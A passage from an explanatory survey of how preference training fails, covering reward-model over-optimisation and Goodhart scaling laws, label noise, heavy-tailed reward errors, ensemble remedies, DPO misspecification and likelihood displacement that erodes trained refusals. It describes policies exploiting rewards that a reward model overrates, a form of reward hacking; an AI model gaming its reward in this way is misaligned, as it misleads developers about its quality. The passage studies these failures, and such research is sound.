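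Later experiments let people train learners that responded to them. Some algorithms maximised reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind. People taught both sorts to stay on the path, but only the learners that inferred the teacher's aim went into the house consistently, while the reward-maximisers circled. The reward-maximisers' teachers could have broken the loops by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps, but they showed no sign of doing so more than the other teachers. Ho and colleagues note that the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it.

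Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had called these loops "positive circuits" and traced them to people's tendency to give more reward than punishment. The loops appear when a learner gives heavy weight to future rewards. TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human trainers, avoids them by predicting the trainer's immediate feedback for each available action and taking the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't count future praise, so the praise it could collect by repeating a loop doesn't affect which action it takes.

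TAMER still assumes that a given action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't give feedback this way. Participants watched a virtual dog perform badly, passably or well in two rounds. In a third round, they all saw it take the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that route earned an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. The participants were responding sensibly to whether the dog had improved, but a method that expects fixed rewards would treat these differences as noise.

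MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, on that reading. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is what to expect from the learner's present behaviour. A mediocre action has a positive advantage for a poor learner and a negative one for a good learner, and praise for a mastered action fades towards zero. TAMER can mistake that fading for a sign that the action has become less valuable, and unlearn it.

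Loops need a sequence of steps with separate rewards. In the basic form of RLHF, raters compare two complete answers to one prompt, so the language model has no such steps to repeat and this failure does not carry over. The comparison also gives the rater an explicit baseline, the other answer, which a lone thumbs-up lacks.

### When label noise is harmless

Random flips do not change the order of two answers if they affect fewer than half the labels. The same holds for a whole set of answers to one prompt, provided that raters compare every pair equally often and give enough labels. The fitted scores then put the answers in order of overall win rate, and uniform flipping moves all the win rates towards one half without reordering them. Best-of-N sampling, which depends only on ranks, would return the same answers. A trained policy would stay closer to the base policy at the same β, because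 the gaps between scores are smaller.

Wu tested how random errors affect real reward models by flipping a random share of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16 per cent flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 per cent for one with 2 billion. Accuracy on test pairs with unflipped labels changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points at 10 per cent flipped and by 4.5 points at 30 per cent. Wu treats this as a warning that accuracy hides corrupted labels. The arithmetic also predicts this result, because random flips shrink the score gaps long before they change which response scores higher.

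Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were flipped. When half were flipped, so that the labels carried no information, the selected responses were about as good as random draws from the base policy, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose among more responses. Pure noise therefore removed the benefit of feedback but did not make the outputs worse than they would have been without it.

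Which labels are flipped matters more than the overall flip rate. Wu also deliberately reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. Neither reversal is random noise, since every label in the chosen group was wrong. But tired or hurried raters are likely to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so most labels in some group of comparisons can be wrong even when the average error rate is modest.

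Even when raters are wrong less than half the time on every pair, their errors can do harm if the error rate depends on something the reward model can detect. If raters err 10 per cent of the time when the better answer is longer and 40 per cent when it is shorter, the majority is still right on every pair, but the scores that fit these labels add 1.30 for being better and 0.90 for being longer. Between two equally good answers, training will favour the longer one. The same goes for any other feature that makes raters err more often in one direction, such as agreement with the user, a confident tone or familiar phrasing.

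Even uniform noise may strengthen a shortcut when data are limited. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them flipped. Subtle signs of quality are harder to learn than length, so they are probably the first to disappear. Any noise that has not averaged out by the end of reward-model training becomes a fixed error in the scores, so a response the reward model overrates by accident will get the same undeserved reward every time the policy produces it.

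## Why does quality rise and then fall as the reward is pushed harder?

Hard optimisation can favour rare responses that the reward model overrates, like the impressive answer in the three-answer example. To find where quality starts to fall in a real system, people have to judge true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and paying them is expensive.

### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores were treated as the truth. The researchers used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They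 then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. Both use the distance d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b·log d)

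The paper's fitted constants α and β are written a and b here, because β already stands for optimisation strength. The constant a governs the early gains, and b governs how fast the reward model's errors reduce them. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. If the formulas still hold that far out, optimising past the point where the curve returns to zero leaves the model worse than it was at the start. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

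Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). When they then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve accurately predicted the new results.

Such smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. By N = 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

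### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, but b was smaller for larger ones, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

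The size of the language model being trained had little effect on the KL at which quality began to fall. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Developers add a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, and the penalised ones had higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

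KL is also a poor measure for comparing systems. PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a similar problem across model sizes. Under a training method that doesn't explicitly keep the model close to its starting policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose for another.

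The gold model's labels contain no human mistakes, so these curves measure only the damage from imperfectly learning the labels. If people reward answers that merely look right, their errors add to that damage. Lambert describes an experiment that is closer to practice because it used human comparisons. Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This test still can't detect any bias shared by the raters in both halves.

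### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still falls under DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven settings of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

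Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three methods. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. With loose KL limits, many runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, the form they used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't determine the exact curve.

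Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy has changed the probabilities of the first two answers by the same factor, regardless of what happens to the third. If the first two started out equally likely, the policy can give each of them half the probability, or give almost all of it to the third answer, which nobody judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data. Measuring how accurately the model predicts preferences, the usual check on a reward model, would not catch this, because within a given model size that accuracy had no clear relation to the quality of the trained policy.

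### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. But *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

Their theory uses a simplified world in which each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. A given prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant, and the base policy chooses among these without regard to their reward. However cleverly a developer uses the labels, the average gain over the base policy is then at most

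τ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two separate ceilings. The first comes from the budget. Let D be the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average. Under the base policy, the average of exp(tD) is at most exp(t²τ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality from information theory limits the average of tD under a new policy to the KL plus the logarithm of that base average. Hence

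gain ≤ K/t + tτ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/τ, where it equals τ√(2K). So even with a perfect reward, gains grow only with the square root of the KL, which makes √KL a natural measure of distance.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant responses in the data. The expected maximum of n normal draws exceeds their mean by at most τ√(2·log n), and here n is about 2pM.

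A policy can come close to both ceilings. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them fully. The policy can then pick the highest-ranked member of a random group, where the KL budget sets the group's size. Because this ranks only about √(2M) responses rather than M, the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of up to √2 when M is large. Random label noise changes the constants for finite datasets but not the form of the law.

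In practice, the KL budget K should grow only in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, KL is close to log N − 1, so if K rises one for one with log M, N can double when the number of comparisons M doubles. But with p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data ceiling by only 37 per cent.

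Aouad and colleagues tested the law over exactly that range. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. They optimised both by best-of-N and by reweighting the responses by exp(βr), as the ideal trained policy would.

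A straight line in √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in those peaks when the labels were noiseless, and 95 to 96 per cent when noise reversed about a third of them. The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is strong, since those curves explained only 57 and 80 per cent for the smallest proxy. But log M explained 99.0 per cent there, compared with 99.2 for √log M, and it did very slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The two fits differed clearly only for the larger proxies. Each fit used ten models. The added comparisons came from added prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied ones. The fits concern the height of the peak, while the rule for K, which concerns its position, rests mainly on the theory.

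The theorem also doesn't explain why quality falls. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, each response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the labels. The true reward of the chosen response therefore equals its score on average, so a larger budget can stop improving quality but can't lower it. Real reward models don't move their scores toward the average when they have little evidence, and the decline must come from the resulting errors.

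### Rare, enormous errors

The reward r is the true utility u plus an error e, so r = u + e. Whether a KL penalty can contain the error depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, even a slow one such as exp(−t/100).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

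When rewards are heavy-tailed, a tiny change to the policy can raise average reward a lot. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³. Responses that score above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion draws. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time raises average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces responses that score above a million, once in every 100,000 draws, the gain is still about 15 and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), the first change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

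If utility itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy must have almost the same average utility. The developer sees a very high reward and a small KL, but the model is only about as useful as it was before training. The proof shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely push reward and KL up together. They consider the failure more plausible when developers hold KL at a fixed target.

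Light-tailed error that is independent of utility does not do this damage. It drops out of the training formula, as an unrelated spurious feature does in Gans's mixed reward, so average utility rises with β just as it would if the reward contained no error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying selection, which keeps only the candidates with the highest measured scores. It separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further selection stops helping, from a strong form, where further selection does harm. When true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measurement error is independent of it, average quality rises to a plateau if the error is exponential, but if the error follows a power law, such as the 1/t³ tail above, average quality rises and then falls back towards one half, its value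 without selection.

Quality falls because, when errors follow a power law, the larger an error already is, the further beyond that size it is likely to extend. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cut-off, so if it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores among the candidates that pass therefore tend to belong to the worse ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, in this setting, selecting fewer than about the top 14 per cent can backfire even when the measure's correlation with quality is 0.99.

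A different penalty can close the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which rises much more when the probability of a rare response is multiplied. In the example above, the first change has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5, and the second has a Rényi divergence of about 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty also kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

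### Light tails and a quality peak all the same

Scores from the reward models tested don't appear to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, and used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores on the chat model's texts were close to a normal distribution. On random strings, the smaller reward model's scores were also close to normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise average reward by only about 0.02.

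Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, which should let quality rise without limit if they are independent of it. They noticed this conflict, having shown that expected quality rises in a straight line with the score when quality and an independent error are both normally distributed. They attribute the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

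On that account, large errors occur mainly on certain kinds of response, often bad ones, so error and utility are not independent. Kwa and colleagues conjecture the same resolution. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavier tails in the open ones too.

An example in a footnote to their paper shows that dependence between error and quality can be enough. Let quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Selecting answers that score above 1 raises average quality from 0 to 0.74. Selecting those that score above 3 lowers it to 0.34, because almost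 all of them are middling answers with large positive errors. At extreme cut-offs, average quality rises again towards 1, the top of the middling range (the paper gives the limit as 0), but never exceeds 1, although much better answers exist.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let utility and error be correlated while keeping the two jointly normal. If utility varies more than error, stronger selection still raises utility without limit, whatever the correlation. No jointly normal case can produce a peak, because expected utility is then a straight-line function of the score, so stronger selection either always helps or always hurts. A rise followed by a fall needs a relationship between error and utility that changes as scores get higher, as in the footnote's example.

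Dependence between error and utility can also make the damage worse. With independent power-law errors, utility falls back to its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low utility, and selection drives average utility down to its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average utility can fall without limit when the error's tails are thickest for the worst outcomes, even if the error has the same mean and variance at every level of utility. Equal average error on good and bad responses is therefore not enough to make a reward safe to optimise.

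The best available explanation is that error and utility are dependent, which fits both the light tails and the falling gold scores. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has yet directly measured how the two vary together at the scores where quality starts to fall.

### Scoring cautiously

If the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, one remedy is to lower the score wherever it is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this with five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained all five on the same data, but varied the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They then compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

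They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, ensembles of small reward models improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under either of the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy, because one very high score can still pull the mean up.

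Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the final score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO, then found that one reward model with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models while using less compute.

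Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining scores are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −(1/β)·log E[exp(−βr)]

The average is over the plausible values of the reward, such as the ensemble's scores. The formula gives the mean as β approaches zero and the lowest score as β grows without limit. In between, it gives approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. If four models score a response at 3 and the fifth scores it at 0, the mean is 2.4, but the cautious reward at β = 1 is 1.43. Under this formula, a developer who optimises harder should also penalise disagreement more.

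Theory supports using pessimistic reward estimates under certain conditions. Earlier work summarised by Aouad and colleagues proved that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the right responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves on best-of-N in a simplified model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward exploitation, but in small grid worlds rather than language models.

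All these methods depend on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. Five models trained on the same labels will disagree about responses the labels provide little information about, but if the raters consistently favoured longer answers, all five may overrate length with little disagreement. Coste and colleagues' test could not expose this weakness, because their labels came from the same gold model that judged the results, and the simulated label noise was random.

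Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes responses that were once unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a given distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, if the constants in their reinforcement learning curve stay the same from round to round.

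## Can correct labels and light training still make a model worse?

DPO can lower the average quality of a model's answers even when the labels are correct and training is light. Light training is safer with a separate reward model, provided that the reward model is accurate on the base policy's responses. But it may still be inaccurate on responses the base policy rarely gives, and training may make those common.

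### Small average error, large loss

Suppose the base policy gives answers worth 0.6 and 0.4 about equally often, and an answer worth 0 once in 10,000 draws. The reward model scores the ordinary answers exactly but scores the worthless one as 1. Its root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers is only 0.01.

Under the ideal training formula, average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.55 at β = 5, then falls to 0.38 at β = 20, where the worthless answer makes up 37 per cent of the output. The early gain occurs because light training raises average utility when Cov0(u,r) is positive. Since r = u + e, this covariance equals Var0(u) + Cov0(u,e), which must be positive if the error e varies less than true quality u. Here the standard deviation is 0.01 for the error and 0.10 for true quality. This guarantee no longer holds on prompts where all the base policy's answers are about equally good.

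How much error a new policy π can meet depends on how far it departs from the base policy. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient, C, the average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over the new policy's responses. If ε is the root-mean-square error under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average |e| under π ≤ ε·√C

A policy that always gave the worthless answer would have C = 10,000, so an error of 0.01 could grow to 1, as it does in the example.

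Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that no method can avoid this problem entirely. For any attainable C of 16 or more, and however a developer uses the reward model, there is a case where the result falls at least ¼·ε·√C short of some policy with coverage coefficient at most C. Suppose a rare answer might be excellent or worthless, and the reward model gives it the same middling score either way. The developer falls short by favouring the answer if it is worthless, or by avoiding it if it is excellent. This shortfall, called regret, is measured against a better policy, so a developer who avoids the answer may have high regret and still have a model no worse than the base policy.

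Changing the penalty can prevent the worst losses. Huang, Block and colleagues replace KL with χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π0 − 1)² over the base policy's responses. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π0(y|x)·max(0, β(r(x,y) − λ(x)))

where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's multiplier now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially. In the example at β = 20, the worthless answer's share is 0.1 per cent and average quality is 0.599. The same caution would hold back a rare answer that really was excellent. The method nevertheless comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, while best-of-N and the KL penalty can miss it at any setting.

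Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a similar penalty into a variant of DPO. The number of comparisons this variant needs depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas methods without such a penalty generally need data that cover every policy they might produce. The method's guarantee also means that the trained model is never much worse than the base policy.

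### Probability that leaks outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that probability can go even to a response the base policy never gives, when DPO has accurately learned the rewards of all the other responses.

Suppose the base policy gives only two answers, and the reward implied by the DPO policy is 0.1 too low for each, so the mean squared error is only 0.01. At β = 1, each answer has e^(−0.1) times its ideal probability, which leaves 9.5 per cent of the total for a third answer that the base policy never gives. The KL divergence from the base policy is therefore infinite, and the formal training objective is minus infinity. The actual loss of quality depends on how bad the third answer is.

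DPO's loss does not reflect the leak, but PPO's KL penalty would, because PPO samples from the current policy. Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, using fresh, unlabelled responses. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

### When the mix of comparisons decides the direction

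Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever converge to the policy in that construction. Their own example uses the policy that minimises DPO's loss, with unlimited comparisons and a base policy that gives every response equally often.

Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so 73 per cent prefer A to C, 73 per cent prefer B to A, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. The language model has a single adjustable parameter, θ, which starts at 0. It produces A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so any change to θ that makes A more likely also makes B less likely.

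DPO's implied reward for this policy is θ/β for A, −θ/β for B and 0 for C, plus a shared constant. If every comparison is between A and C, DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting θ = β, which makes B, the best response, the least likely. If every comparison is between A and B, the implied lead of B over A is −2θ/β. Setting this to 1 gives θ = −β/2, which makes B more likely.

| Training at β = 1 | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
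|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, only A–C pairs | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, only A–B pairs | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

When the data contain all three pairs, the slope of the loss at θ = 0 determines the direction of training. Writing n for the number of comparisons of each pair, DPO lowers average reward if

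n(A,C) > 2·n(A,B) + 1.65·n(B,C)

That happens once A–C pairs make up more than about 65 per cent of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common. With a smaller β, average reward falls less, but it still falls. With A–C pairs alone and β = 0.1, it drops to 1.97.

The problem arises because one parameter cannot represent three independent rewards, which Gopalan and colleagues call misspecification. DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express, giving the most weight to the pairs that appear most often. RLHF uses the same one-parameter policy but optimises the average reward of the policy's outputs. If the reward model is right, RLHF cannot end below the starting average reward, because it can always stay at θ = 0.

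The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the training data. With unrestricted offsets, DPO could fit every comparison without changing the policy, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not alter the policy RLHF chooses under light training. In the example, A and B must have equal offsets. The true rewards then fit exactly at θ = −β/2, for any mix of pairs that connects all three responses. This matches RLHF when β is small, but at β = 1 it gives an average reward of 2.20, compared with 2.42 for RLHF.

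Gopalan and colleagues used DPO and AuxDPO to train Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The base model scored 25.4 per cent, DPO 27.1 and AuxDPO 39.3. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects listed, including history, where it fell from 38.1 to 32.6 per cent. The results favour AuxDPO but do not show that misspecification caused DPO's losses, because the preference data differed from the exam in many ways and the comparison did not include RLHF.

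### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's while both fall, as long as the loser's falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winner's probability. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same answer in different words.

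The simplest case has responses of one token each. A language model converts the prompt into a vector, h, and stores a vector W_z for every token z. A token's score is the inner product W_z·h, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. For a winner y+ and a loser y−,

log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x) = (W_y+ − W_y−)·h

A gradient step widens the gap by moving h in the direction W_y+ − W_y−. This changes the score of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_y+ − W_y−), so the token whose score rises most may be one that appears in neither response.

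Suppose each token's vector were a single number, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" changes h in the direction of the difference between their numbers, −1 − (−2) = +1, so h increases. If the model began with 85 per cent on "No", 10 per cent on "Never" and 5 per cent on "Yes", raising h by 2 would leave 24 per cent on "No", almost nothing on "Never" and 76 per cent on "Yes". Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps raise the preferred answer's probability, so displacement is not inevitable. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is stronger when the vectors of the preferred and rejected answers are more closely aligned.

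The same reversal occurred in real models when each was trained with DPO on a single prompt asking it to agree or disagree with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the tokens that became more likely were variants such as "yes".

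The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and used an automated judge to identify refusals. They always ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts still fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

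### Removing pairs that are too alike

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They add up the vectors at each position of the winner, do the same for the loser, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. Among subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, those with higher scores had larger falls in the winner's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

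They then kept only the 5 per cent of safety pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on those pairs no longer lowered refusal rates. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. However, filtering discards most of the data, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15 per cent of the pairs.

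Later work has mostly changed the loss instead. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added an imitation term to DPO and found that it largely suppressed the fall in the probability of preferred responses, but did not test whether the fall would have occurred without the term. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that such a term does not always protect against over-optimisation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty, and its new loss reduced displacement in experiments. The paper proves that the condition behind this loss is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

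Displacement, a fall in the preferred response's probability, is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so much displacement is probably benign. Song and colleagues simulated comparisons that omitted the best of 100 responses but included others that shared features with it. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the missing best one. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses without any information about their quality. Displacement is riskier where few answers are acceptable. This may help explain why several studies found that DPO worsened mathematics and reasoning, as reported in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026).

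### Coverage and capacity

These failures happen either because the comparisons do not cover responses that the trained model will produce, or because the model is too constrained to fit the comparisons. The worthless answer in 10,000 and the leaked 9.5 per cent are failures of coverage. In the three-response example, the base policy gives each response a third of the time, so the problem is the model's capacity rather than coverage. Both problems are involved when refusals turn into compliance, because pairs of refusals include no harmful answers, yet training on them still changes the probability of harmful answers through the model's shared parameters.

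*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. The reward model can then only approximate those preferences, and the approximation that best fits the starting policy's responses may be a poor fit for the responses the policy gives later in training.

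Whether RLHF or DPO does worse therefore depends on whether the reward model or the policy is the limiting factor. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares the two methods with exact optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the policy can represent the ideal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO still finds the best policy and RLHF may not. When both are limited, neither method is consistently better.

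The remedies also differ. New comparisons on the policy's latest responses improve coverage, but more A–C pairs would not have fixed the one-parameter model. A larger model might represent all three rewards, but it would still have no evidence about a response that nobody had judged.

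## Why does preference training make models agree with users?

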